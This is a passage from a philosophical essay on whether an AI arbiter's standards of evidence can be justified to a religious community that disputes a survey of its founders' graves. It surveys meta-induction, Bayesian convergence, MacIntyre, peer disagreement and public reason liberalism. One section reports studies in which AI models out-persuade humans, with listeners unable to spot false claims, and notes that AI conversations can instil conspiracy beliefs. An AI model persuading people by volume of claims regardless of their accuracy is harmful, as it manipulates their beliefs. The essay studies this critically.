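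Schurz's two conditions don't beg the question if the parties apply them to new predictions. The surveyors and the elders can write down their forecasts, then open a trench and look into it together. The community already accepts Observation, and its members know from ordinary life that two independent witnesses are better than one. The hadith critic who collected about seventeen versions of one teacher's reports relied on the same idea.

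Applying the conditions to the distant past is less even-handed. A single event from centuries ago, whether a healing or a minor battle, will rarely have left many independent accounts. Pitts argues that when a report fails the conditions, we should suspend judgment rather than conclude that nothing happened. That seems right, so a fair forecaster would leave the entry blank. Counting it as a failure for the keepers would decide the issue against them.

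In the example, leaving the four disputed sites blank gives both methods five points out of six, and so equal weight. Two methods that make the same forecast always get the same score for it, so only the cases where their forecasts differ can separate them. If the parties dispute the outcome of every such case, the methods must tie on the outcomes both parties accept.

Meta-induction can therefore favour the AI's standards without begging the question only where the two methods have disagreed and both sides accept how it turned out. For example, when a prophet publicly names a date for the end of the world and the date passes, everyone can see that the prediction failed. Science has a far better record of predicting eclipses and the effects of drugs, but that record is of limited use here because the community relies on the same methods for those subjects and the keepers never offered a forecast.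 According to Schurz, a track record supports a method for particular kinds of prediction, so the operators need a record of predictions about burials.

### Prophets who rarely disagree with science

Pitts points out that hardly anyone has ever relied on the kind of rival to induction that philosophers have usually imagined, an oracle or a demon that competes in every round. Real believers use induction nearly all the time and make a few exceptions, such as for a promise from God or a warning from a prophet.

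The formula handles these exceptions badly. Suppose a prophet agrees with science in 9,997 rounds out of 10,000 and is right in the three where they disagree. The prophet then leads by three points, which in a pool of two methods earns only about 52% of the weight. The next time the two disagree, the mix will be almost exactly halfway between them. A prophet who was wrong all three times would still have about 48%. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the mix to fall about 147 points behind the better method over 10,000 rounds, and three missed prophecies hardly affect the average.

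The forecaster could instead count only the rounds in which the two disagree. Three successes out of three would then give the prophet about 97% of the weight. But after three rounds the theorem allows an average shortfall of 0.85 out of a possible 1, so it offers almost no protection against a lucky guesser. If the prophet dies after the third prediction, there may never be enough evidence to tell luck from foresight. The community also relies on induction in everyday life and makes a rare exception for the founders' burial place, and the theorem's guarantee is weakest for such rare disagreements.

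The mix is guaranteed to keep up only with the methods in the pool, so if they are all poor, it may be poor too. A later paper by Sterkenburg with the same main title, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds as the pool expands. People keep inventing methods, and a future one might be better than all the present ones. Schurz has extended the theorem to growing pools, provided the number of methods increases more slowly than exponentially.

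That extension still covers only methods whose forecasts and past results the forecaster can obtain. Elders who think it faithless to test the recitation may decline to supply its forecasts or results. The council could then truthfully say that it had used the best available method, even though the method the community cares about was not among those compared.

### Beliefs that predict nothing of their own

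Some beliefs can't be scored because they imply no predictions. The belief that the founders watch over the slope is compatible with anything a surveyor might find there, so meta-induction gives no reason to accept or reject it.

Similarly, the elder who holds that God hides the graves from diggers expects empty trenches, as the surveyors do. If the forecaster scores predictions about what people will see there, the elder and the surveyors will always get the same score.

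The operators can still ask when the elder adopted this belief. If the keepers said before the first trench that diggers would find bones, that forecast failed, and a later explanation doesn't change that. But if the tradition had always been that the graves were hidden, the operators have no failed forecast to cite and would have to argue that a slope without graves is the simpler explanation. That may be a good argument, but it relies on a preference for simplicity, which they would need to defend separately from the record of predictions.

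### Whether shared evidence brings opinions together

Subjective Bayesians also hope to reach agreement without a neutral judge. If two people revise their opinions by the same rule and see the same evidence, the evidence may eventually outweigh their different starting opinions. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind. It applies when neither person gives zero probability to any event to which the other gives a positive probability, where an event may be a whole pattern of results stretching into the future. Each person can then be certain that their two sets of forecasts will become as close as we like if the evidence keeps coming.

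The condition fails if an elder gives zero probability to the slope being empty. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor that reflects the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays there. Likewise, a council member who gives zero probability to the slope containing graves would not change their mind even if someone found a skeleton.

People can also break the condition without meaning to. Suppose someone tries to be impartial by giving every possible sequence of results the same probability. If there are three trenches, each of which may or may not contain a grave, there are eight sequences, and each gets one eighth. After two empty trenches, two sequences remain, so the third trench is equally likely to be empty or not. The same is true of the next trench after a thousand empty ones, so this person never learns from experience. By contrast, someone who uses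 Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary result of each kind to the record, gives an 11 in 12 chance of another empty trench after ten in a row. The two never agree, because giving all sequences the same probability means giving zero probability to any long-run share of empty trenches other than half.

Even when the condition holds, agreement can take too long. Suppose an elder puts the chance that a slope has no graves at one in a billion, and each survey is 20 times as likely to find nothing if there are none. Seven independent surveys would have to find nothing before the elder thought the slope was probably empty. However much evidence the surveyors collect, someone could have started with an opinion so extreme that they would still be unconvinced. The theorem also concerns only forecasts of what people will observe. The surveyor and the elder who believes in hidden graves already agree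 on those forecasts, so digging more trenches won't bring them closer to agreeing on whether the founders are there.

Sterkenburg shows that Bayesian forecasting is a special case of meta-induction, which lets us calculate how much the starting weights can matter. Suppose the forecaster measures loss by −ln p, where p is the probability that a method gave to what actually happened. To find the probability that the mix gives to the whole record, we multiply each method's starting weight by the probability it gave to that record, then add the results. The sum can't be smaller than any of its terms, so the total loss of the mix exceeds that of any given method by at most −ln w, where w is that method's starting weight. This maximum is about 0.7 for a starting weight of one half and about 14 for one in a million, and there is no maximum for a starting weight of zero.

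Schurz's forecaster avoids personal starting probabilities by weighting every method in the pool equally at the start. But somebody still has to choose the pool. If the council leaves out the keepers' recitation, it in effect gives that method a starting weight of zero, and however often the keepers are right, their predictions won't affect the mix until someone adds them.

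## Arguing from the other side's own standards

Meta-induction can favour the surveyors over the keepers only where both sides accept how a prediction turned out. Where they don't, the operators can argue from what the elders already believe. An argument begs the question against someone if it uses a premise they have reason to accept only if they already accept the conclusion. If the elders hold every premise and would make every inference themselves, they can't object that the argument begs the question.

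### Premises the elders already hold

Suppose the community's own chronicle says that well-diggers once found the third keeper's tomb some distance from where the recitation placed it. The keepers at the time changed the wording, and their successors have recited the new version ever since. The operators could argue as follows.

1. The keepers were right to correct the recitation.
2. They corrected it because of what people found in the ground.
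3. So what people find in the ground can be a good reason to correct the recitation.
4. Nothing in the scripture or the recitation makes an exception for the founders' graves.
5. So the results of the survey can be a reason to doubt the recited burial place.

The elders can follow this argument without accepting the AI's ranking of excavation above recitation. The operators also don't have to accept the keepers' authority, as long as they are open about not accepting it. If the argument works, it gives the elders a reason in Lynch and Silva's sense.

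The elders could still avoid the conclusion by deciding that the earlier keepers were wrong and rejecting premise 1. A better reply is that finding a tomb in the wrong place is different from finding nothing at all. The operators would then need a case in which keepers counted an empty hole as evidence.

Even when an argument of this kind succeeds, it doesn't establish how much the elders should doubt the burial place. Its conclusion also depends on what happens to be in the chronicle. If the keepers had ignored the well-diggers, the same form of argument would have supported ignoring the surveyors. So the operators can justify a standard to the elders in this way without showing that the standard is a good one.

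### When a tradition fails by its own standards

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a more ambitious argument of this kind, which could give people reason to leave their tradition for a rival. He holds that logic alone can't settle disputes between traditions, and that any further standards people use belong to some tradition. But he still thinks one tradition can turn out to be rationally superior to another.

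*Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) begins with crises in ordinary life. A man believes his employers value him highly, and then they suddenly fire him. He needs to find out what they really thought of him and how he could have misread them for so long.

Traditions can have such crises too. Grant explains in *Thomist or Relativist?* that a tradition is in an epistemological crisis when its members recognise problems by their own standards and repeatedly fail to solve them. They may then study a rival tradition until they understand it as its own members do and can see their old tradition from its point of view. They have good reason to switch to the rival if it explains why their old tradition was bound to run into these problems, overcomes the problems by using better concepts or dropping a mistaken assumption,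 and is not in a crisis of its own.

The history of physics offers a good example of this kind of argument. Aristotle held that a thrown stone moves sideways only while something pushes it, and that the air pushes it after it leaves the hand. In the fourteenth century Jean Buridan, a Paris philosopher who worked within the Aristotelian tradition, pointed out that a spinning top keeps turning although it leaves no space behind it for air to rush into. He added that a lance sharpened at both ends flies as well as one with a blunt back, although air could hardly push on a point. Buridan kept the principle that motion needs a mover but put the mover inside the stone, as an "impetus" that the thrower gives it. His successors disagreed about what impetus was and whether it faded by itself.

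In the seventeenth century, Galileo and then Descartes dropped the principle. Under the law of inertia, a moving body keeps its speed and direction unless something changes them, so nothing has to push the stone along. The new physics also explained the old mistake, since friction and air resistance slow nearly everything on Earth, and people who watched carts and oxen would naturally conclude that motion needs a constant push. An Aristotelian could follow this explanation because it started from things Aristotelians had also observed.

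As Grant points out, such a conversion requires no neutral standards, because the old tradition's standards reveal the problem and the new tradition's standards explain and solve it. The main objection is that an Aristotelian could deny that the problem had been solved. The Aristotelians had asked what keeps the stone moving, and when the new physicists replied that nothing needs to, he could say they had abandoned the question instead of answering it. To count their reply as a solution, he would have to accept a standard of the new physics, that a theory can be good without providing the sort of cause he was looking for.

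*In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) reports that many critics think MacIntyre's theory either contradicts his view of rationality or depends on the standards of his own tradition. Seipel rejects this objection. The objection does seem too strong in the case of the stone, because Buridan's criticisms of the air theory did not depend on the new physics. But it is right about the later steps. The Aristotelians could recognize by their own standards that they had a problem, but they could not conclude that inertia was the answer without some change in those standards.

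The theory also doesn't help the operators if the community isn't in a crisis. Suppose two lines of keepers recited different slopes, and generations of elders had failed to reconcile them. Archaeologists could then offer to explain the conflict, by showing how place names shift as people retell them, and to settle it by digging. But the actual community has only one line of keepers and has an explanation for the empty trenches, so it may have no serious problem by its own standards.

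The elders could also use this argument against the AI. Philosophers in the AI's tradition have tried for centuries to justify induction, and many have failed by their own standards. A believer can explain that nature is regular because God keeps it so. If the failure counts as a crisis, MacIntyre's conditions might favour the believer, though the explanation would support a recited burial place no more than it supports radar. MacIntyre would not object if a religious tradition won, since he ended *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) by declaring his allegiance to the tradition of Thomas Aquinas.

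### Choosing methods without knowing one's place

When people run out of evidence for a basic standard, they may still have practical reasons to adopt it. Michael Lynch's *In Praise of Reason* (2012) suggests a way to find practical reasons that both sides could share. Lynch adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society.

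Imagine that people joining a new town must choose the methods its schools, courts and council will favour for settling questions of fact. They don't know whether they will be rich or poor, leaders or newcomers. Lynch thinks they would prefer methods that give the same result when repeated, work on many kinds of problem, can be checked by other people, and rely on abilities most people have. Observation and induction do well on all four counts. People who don't know what position they will hold have reason to avoid a method that only a few can use, because everyone else would have to depend on those few.

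This argument appeals to an interest the elders probably share, that of not being at the mercy of people whose claims they can't check. It relies on ordinary predictions about how institutions behave, which the elders also make, but it doesn't assume that observation is a reliable way to learn about the founders.

Whether a believer would choose as Lynch says depends on what else she has forgotten besides her place in the town. Suppose an elder keeps her religious beliefs and is 95% sure that her scripture is true. She will expect a town that follows it to get important things right, and to benefit her whether she turns out to be a keeper or a newcomer. Not knowing her place therefore gives her little reason to prefer trenches.

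Lynch could make her forget her beliefs as well. She would then probably choose observation, but once she had her beliefs back, she could object that the experiment had removed what she considers her best evidence. The surveyors would object in the same way if someone asked them to choose methods without assuming that eyes work.

The wording of the choice also matters. If one option is "follow this scripture", and it is her own scripture, the believer will take it. But if the option is "follow whatever revelation is established in the town", and five religions are equally likely to be the established one, she has a one in five chance of living under her own scripture. She then has reason to prefer methods that members of all five religions can check. The second wording seems fairer, because members of every religion would want the first to name their own scripture. But a believer who thinks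 truth matters more than fairness needn't accept it.

Some believers would choose as Lynch says anyway. They may distrust officials who claim to speak for God, or know that their ancestors were ruled by someone else's scripture. That gives them a good reason to let courts and councils rely on public checks, but not to believe that the slope is empty, because a method that is fair to everyone can still be wrong about a particular slope.

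### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

The disagreement might also be evidence. If honest and intelligent people think the AI is wrong, perhaps it should be less confident. The operators could reply that the elders believe there are graves when there are none, so they are mistaken this time and can be ignored, but the operators could dismiss anyone who disagreed with them in the same way.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen proposes a rule against such replies, called Independence. Under this rule, a person judging how far to trust someone else's belief about a claim should not rely on the reasoning behind their own belief about it. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If each sets their own calculation aside, neither has a reason to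 think the other is more likely to have made a mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

Adam Elga, who defends a similar requirement, imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn who won. If one of them could be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, she would eventually become almost certain that she was the better judge, without checking anything. Roxanne made the same mistake with her petrol gauge.

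Independence doesn't always require people to become less confident when someone disagrees with them. In one of Christensen's examples, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are almost always wrong. A reader is sure that hers is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a single true-or-false claim, and errors are independent, her confidence in that claim should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the two almanacs contradict each other on 17 unrelated claims in a row, the stranger's is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and she can go back to trusting her own. She infers this from the number of disagreements, without assuming that her almanac is right about any of the 17 claims.

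The operators can't dismiss the elders like this. The elders agree with the surveyors about nearly everything except the founders, and their disagreements about the founders all come from the same two norms. However many of these disagreements there are, they don't count as separate signs of faulty judgment.

The rule helps less as a dispute widens. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and only those with foil hats can think straight. He disputes almost everything another person could use to assess him. Once that person sets all of it aside, they have nothing left with which to judge which of the two is more reliable.

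Independence doesn't settle this case, because it governs only how to assess the other person, not what to do with the result. Christensen considers two ways to complete it. The first requires people to move towards the other view unless they have independent reason to think themselves more reliable, so they would have to give up most of their beliefs on meeting the man in the hat. The second requires them to move only as far as they have independent reason to think the other person is about as reliable as they are, so they could ignore the man. Christensen prefers the second, because the first in effect requires an answer to the sceptic that doesn't beg the question. But the second also allows the man in the hat to ignore everyone else.

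In Elga's example, which is closer to the hillside case, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related moral, religious and factual matters. Elga thinks that if Ann sets all these matters aside, there is no fact about how reliable she would consider Beth. Christensen replies that Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. That is true, but Ann also needs a view on whether these qualities make someone reliable about the morality of abortion, and she may have set that view aside too.

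On the hillside, the rule works well for some questions. If a surveyor and an elder disagree about how deep a trench went, each can judge the other's eyesight and honesty without relying on a view about the graves. For the graves themselves, the AI has to set aside both its inference from the empty trenches and its ranking of excavation above recitation. It still has reason to think the keepers are sincere and have well-trained memories. But part of the dispute is how much a trained memory shows about a burial eleven generations ago. In *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, Barker accordingly treats disputes that come from conflicting epistemic norms as a separate problem from ordinary ones.

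So the AI should probably be somewhat less sure of itself than if nobody had disagreed, but the rule doesn't determine by how much. Philosophers also disagree about the rule. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to it and proposes a revised version.

### An AI that wins arguments

The operators might stop worrying about premises and let the AI talk to the elders. If most of the elders came to agree with it, the dispute would be over, and the operators might conclude that they had justified the AI's standards.

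The AI might well succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

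Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion 4.7 points further than the control chat did. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points further than the control, after choosing the proposals and doing an average of eight hours of paid research. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

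The fourth experiment measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21p compared with the control chat, and the canvassers by about 7p.

The AI's speed seems to explain much of its advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

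Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. This comparison covered only 13 groups, and the experimenters did not vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of the messages. People also seemed unable to tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

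When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These conversations were about policy, and nobody tried to change anyone's standards of evidence. Studies of conspiracy beliefs come closer to the operators' problem. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans, who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds in the treatment group, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The treatment group's belief in their theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of the AI's claims and rated nearly all of them as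 true.

This looks like an argument from the other side's own standards, because the participants had offered photographs, documents and odd coincidences as evidence and the AI answered in the same terms. The result is therefore relevant mainly to elders whose trust in scripture is derived, for example from trust in the witnesses and the scribes. An elder whose trust is basic has offered no such evidence for the AI to correct.

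Conversations with AI can also lead people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to a later study by Costello and others (2026) that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

### What assent can show

If an AI can win people over to true and false conclusions alike, their agreement is weak evidence that it gave them a good reason. Suppose it wins over 50% of elders when its argument is good by their norms and 45% when the argument is bad. One elder's agreement then raises the probability that the argument is good from, say, 50% to only about 53%. Agreement from a hundred elders wouldn't add much if they had all heard the same fluent presentation and missed the same flaw.

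The operators could collect better evidence by asking the elders to write down, before any conversation, which premises and forms of reasoning they accept. The AI would then have to fit its whole argument on a page or two, using only those premises and forms of reasoning. Elders who had never talked to it could go through the argument slowly, with the community's own scholars there to raise objections and look up the passages. This would remove the advantage the AI gets from producing 37 claims in 15 minutes.

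The operators could also test whether the elders' agreement depends on the quality of the argument. Volunteers from the community would read several versions of it. They would be told that some versions contained a deliberate mistake, but not which ones. If the volunteers accepted the flawed versions as often as the sound one, their agreement would show very little. If they rejected the flawed versions, could explain the sound one in their own words and still accepted it six months later, the operators would have good evidence that they had justified their conclusion to the elders.

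They would still need separate evidence that the standard leads to the truth, such as a record of surveys at sites where both sides agree on what was in the ground.

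## Whether an arbiter's authority requires standards that all can accept

Even if the operators had a good record of surveys and an argument the elders accepted, the elders could still ask who gave the AI the right to settle the matter. If the operators fail to convince them, the council will still have to put the road somewhere. Many political philosophers think nobody may impose a decision on people without reasons those people could accept. If this applies to the facts behind a decision as well as the values, a good record is not enough to give the AI authority.

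### Correct, legitimate and accepted verdicts

A verdict is correct if it matches the facts. It is legitimate if the arbiter had the right to decide, and accepted if the people it binds recognise that right.

If the council simply imposed a finding, the finding could be correct without being legitimate, and Estlund's example of a mistaken jury shows that a legitimate verdict can be wrong. Whether people accept a finding is a separate matter from whether it is correct or legitimate. The elders may recognise a right that the AI doesn't have if a clerk forges a council resolution putting the AI in charge, and they may refuse to recognise the right that a genuine and proper resolution gives it.

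Sociologists often use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance, as Abiri (2026) does in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, while philosophers usually mean the right to exercise authority. Abiri's main example of the gap between performance and acceptance is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should control what others see. Acceptance can also be undeserved. Abiri cites research in which people in China considered policies more legitimate when the government followed proper legal forms, even without independent courts and even when the policy censored online speech. A council that published its AI's rules in numbered clauses might likewise win some trust it hadn't earned.

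### Public reason and uncontroversial science

The best-known account of legitimate power among people who disagree is John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls thinks that people who reason freely and in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex and they have led different lives. Since the law binds all of them, they should defend its most important parts with reasons they sincerely think others could reasonably accept. Estlund argues that even a pope with a direct line to God would have no right to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. An elder could similarly argue that having excellent radar gives surveyors no right to coerce people who don't accept its readings.

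Political values such as equality can't show whether there are bodies in a slope, so Rawls also needs shared rules of inquiry. He lets citizens rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (quoted in Badano and Bonotti 2019, *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*). The elders may cite scripture, as long as someone supports the same policy with public reasons in due course. Rawls applied these limits only to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, which would rarely include a road. But other liberals apply them to all laws, and a road through a sacred site arguably involves religious freedom.

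Whether the rule about science is fair to the community depends on who has to find the science uncontroversial. If only scientists count, the elders' disagreement is irrelevant, but the rule then favours one side's experts from the start. If everyone counts, the claim that empty trenches rule out the founders' graves is controversial, and the council can't use it. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (Jønch-Clausen and Kappel, 2016) criticises Rawls for never explaining what makes science uncontroversial. It examines several ways he could justify giving science a privileged place and concludes that none works.

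Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea that science refines everyday reasoning. Bellolio argues that particular scientific conclusions need only the agreement of the relevant experts, but that the methods of science need wide public acceptance, which they have because people use rougher versions of them every day. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge because it held yesterday already reasons somewhat like a surveyor.

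Gabriele Badano objected that Quine's theory is itself controversial, so liberals can't use it to show that science is neutral. Bellolio replies that a looser claim may be enough, namely that all humans share an evolved capacity for inference. This claim is easier to accept but less useful in the hillside dispute, because the elders have and use this capacity but doubt that anyone can use it to find out where the founders lie.

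Badano and Bonotti's own defence addresses such doubts. They distinguish shareable reasons, which everyone could adopt as their own, from accessible reasons, which everyone could assess by shared standards even if some then reject them. For science, they have in mind five standards that the historian Thomas Kuhn listed: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They think public reasons need only be accessible, because shareability would exclude too much useful science. Climate scientists, for example, agree that human emissions are warming the planet but disagree about how fast the climate will change and how much particular measures would help.

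Badano and Bonotti also require agreement about which subjects a standard covers. This condition excludes philosophical arguments for the existence of God, because many people who use conceptual analysis in other fields deny that it can establish anything about the supernatural. They argue that science meets the condition because hardly anyone denies that it applies to the natural world. Even people who reject evolution on religious grounds usually grant that the scientific evidence has some force.

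An elder who gives the trenches some weight but scripture more fits that description, so the council may cite the survey against her. But the elder who believes that God hides the graves from diggers denies that digging provides any evidence about them. The condition that excludes theology would then make archaeology applied to the founders inaccessible too. Badano and Bonotti could answer that such people are rare in modern societies. However, liberals who require a justification to each person can hardly ignore someone for belonging to a small group.

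In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, Kappel (2021) holds, roughly, that a factual claim relevant to policy belongs to public reason if and only if the experts in well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. His defence, which he calls "dogmatism", is that liberals should insist on this view because it has good philosophical support, while conceding that some minimally rational and well-informed people may not accept it. This is more candid than Rawls's position, but it gives up the idea that legitimate power must rest on facts established by standards that everyone could accept. The elders can still ask why good support for a standard gives anyone the right to impose it.

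Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, argues that the state owes everyone a justification of the facts behind its laws, including people with fringe beliefs, though it need not adopt those beliefs. Some liberals would exempt factual claims from public justification because people don't build their identities around them and experts can settle disputes about them. Bellolio replies that Christianity, for example, depends on a historical claim about the resurrection, and that citizens don't all trust the same experts. He adds that a law based on a factual claim can coerce people just as one based on a moral claim can.

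Believers have a further objection to public reason. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued in 1997 that many religious people think they ought to base their decisions about justice on their religion, so they can't treat it as a private matter. At a council hearing, an elder would have to set aside the norms she considers most important, while a surveyor could rely on all of his. Rawls could reply that the same rule protects her from decisions based on other people's scripture. That protection benefits minorities, but the elder still bears a heavier burden than the surveyor.

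### Different reasons for the same rule

Rawls is usually considered a consensus theorist, because he looks for common reasons or at least common standards. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend the less popular convergence view, which requires neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states a principle that covers both views, that a coercive law is justified in a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. On the convergence view, those reasons can differ. A believer might endorse a day of rest because God commanded it, and an atheist because workers need one. In a passage on The Immanent Frame, Gaus and Vallier say that public justification doesn't require anyone to sort reasons into secular and religious ones.

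The reasons must still be intelligible, meaning that others can see that they are justified by the standards of the person who holds them. The elder's reason, "The scripture places the founders here", is intelligible if she has read the passage carefully, but may not be if she has confused two hills. Badano and Bonotti object that such a reason is private, even if everyone agrees that it is a good reason for her.

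If the convergence view is right, the AI can apply a rule that each side has its own reasons to accept, without needing premises that both accept. Suppose both sides think that destroying the founders' graves would be 50 times as bad as paying for a detour. The road should go round the slope whenever the chance of graves is above 1 in 50, or 2%. After the survey, a council member puts that chance at 5% and an elder puts it at 98%. Both have sufficient reason to choose the detour, so the AI doesn't have to decide whose estimate is better. But the agreement is fragile, because a second independent survey of the same strength would lower the council member's estimate to about 0.25%, and he would then favour the direct route.

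An AI that reported "no graves" when the probability of graves was 5% would have hidden this agreement. Treating a 5% risk as small enough to ignore is a value judgement, and scientists make similar ones whenever they decide how much evidence is enough. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that the moral duty to follow public reason extends to scientific advisers. That duty seems to apply to an AI's operators too when the AI does the adviser's job.

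Convergence protects the elders better than consensus does, because it also lets religious reasons count against a law. But every member of the public gets the same protection. If the elders have sufficient reason to reject any road on the slope, and taxpayers have sufficient reason to reject any detour, neither plan is justified to everyone. Many public reason liberals then apply a presumption against coercion. It is unclear which plan this presumption favours, since the road would override the community's claim to its sacred ground and the detour would make taxpayers pay to protect it.

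People also disagree about public justification. Billingham (2017), in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, argues that we should follow the correct view of it even if some citizens don't consider the resulting laws publicly justified. So this form of convergence, like Kappel's dogmatism, eventually relies on a standard that some people subject to it reject. That may be unavoidable, because some people may also reject the requirement that everyone accept the standard.

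### Raz's test and who benefits

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed a test of authority that doesn't depend on acceptance. Under this test, an authority is normally legitimate for a person if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Most people have reason to avoid dangerous medicines, and they avoid more of them by obeying a competent regulator than by studying the chemistry themselves. The same regulator may have no such authority over an expert pharmacologist. Raz added that people should perhaps make some choices for themselves, such as whom to marry, even if they make them badly.

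One of Raz's examples is an arbitrator, whose decision should reflect the reasons the two parties already had and then replace those reasons. If the parties kept weighing the reasons for themselves afterwards, there would have been little point in going to the arbitrator.

The AI may well pass this test for council members who already trust archaeology. The elders have a strong reason to keep the road off the founders' bodies, so the AI has authority over them on this point only if following it would protect the graves better than following the recitation. That depends on whether the AI or the recitation is the better guide to where the founders are buried. The operators can cite other slopes, and the elders can reply that this one is different. The parties are now arguing about who would benefit from obeying the AI, but they still need the disputed standards to settle that question.

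Raz's test concerns the reasons people really have, so the AI could pass even if no one could show the elders that it does. But a theocrat can likewise argue that, if the scripture is true, even people who see no evidence for it might act on their reasons far better by obeying its keepers. The test has a correct answer in each case, but a council that applies it has to rely on its own view of the facts.

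The elders may also have reasons that accurate findings wouldn't help them act on. Perhaps they owe it to the founders to honour the place the keepers have named, even if the keepers are wrong about the bones. The operators could deny that anyone has such a reason, but they couldn't support that denial with radar.

Part of the case for authority doesn't depend on these disputes. If disagreement has delayed the new road for ten years and people keep dying on the old one, everyone may have reason to want a final decision, whichever way it goes. Raz recognised that authorities can help people coordinate. This is a reason to have an arbiter, but not necessarily an AI, since a judge or even a coin toss could also end the delay.

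### Public reason for algorithms

Some work in AI ethics extends public reason from laws to algorithms. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application and the customer asks for a justification. The bank might cite the software's past successes, the science behind it or even divine providence, and the customer might reject any of these. The bank's explanations would become a formality if its own standards always prevailed, but if the customer's always did, one person with unusual standards could block even an accurate and fair system. The proposed solution is that the bank must be able to account for its system by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept.

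This lets people challenge what a system treats as evidence, as well as whether it treats them fairly. They might ask whether the bank can rely on a correlation without knowing its cause. Similarly, an elder could ask why other sites with empty trenches have had no graves, and whether the same explanation holds on this slope.

Critics reply that agreement doesn't make a principle neutral. A whole society can share values that discriminate against some of its members, and an algorithm that follows those values will discriminate too. They want each generation to audit the moral assumptions it takes for granted. The criticism seems just as strong for standards of evidence. If nearly everyone in the district assumes written records are better than recited ones, an AI that gives recitation little weight will seem to be using common sense, whether or not anyone has compared the two. The auditors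 would also need standards, so an audit can expose an assumption without settling what should replace it.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks which kinds of explanation give citizens power over the algorithms that governments use. Officials could tell a person what change would have reversed a decision, such as having more money in the bank. Pamuk warns that this also increases the state's power, because people will rearrange their lives to satisfy a system they can't question. In the hillside case, officials might say the finding would have been different if the keepers had written down the recitation 200 years ago. Keepers elsewhere would then have a strong reason to write theirs down, and a purely oral tradition could disappear without any debate about whether it should.

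Pamuk thinks that publishing technical details would mostly help AI experts, and that governments should instead justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. That would let citizens hold someone responsible for the choice of standard. But in a district where the community is a small minority, politics may produce the standard its members already reject.

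### When an AI's standard coerces people

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether developers coerce users by choosing the norms an AI follows. In one example, a personal assistant refuses to buy meat. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, the developers haven't coerced her, just as a supermarket doesn't coerce its customers by selling only vegan food. But if that assistant were the only practical way to shop, the restriction could be coercive. Any coercion would come from the people who chose the norms, acting through the AI.

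Steingrüber and Baum discuss norms of conduct, but the same reasoning works for epistemic norms. A chatbot that rates recitation as weak evidence doesn't coerce an elder who can ignore it or use another one. The council's AI is different because its finding binds the community. An intermediate case would arise if every planning office in the country licensed the same model. Its findings might be formally advisory, but a community that moved its case to another office would be judged by the same standard.

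One remedy is to let the people affected choose the norms. Steingrüber and Baum point out that democratic procedures also rest on assumptions, such as that all votes should count equally, which some people might reasonably reject. The procedure would then itself need to be justified before it could justify the norms. People might also agree only on norms too minimal to guide an AI. Steingrüber and Baum tentatively favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one AI or kind of alignment from becoming dominant.

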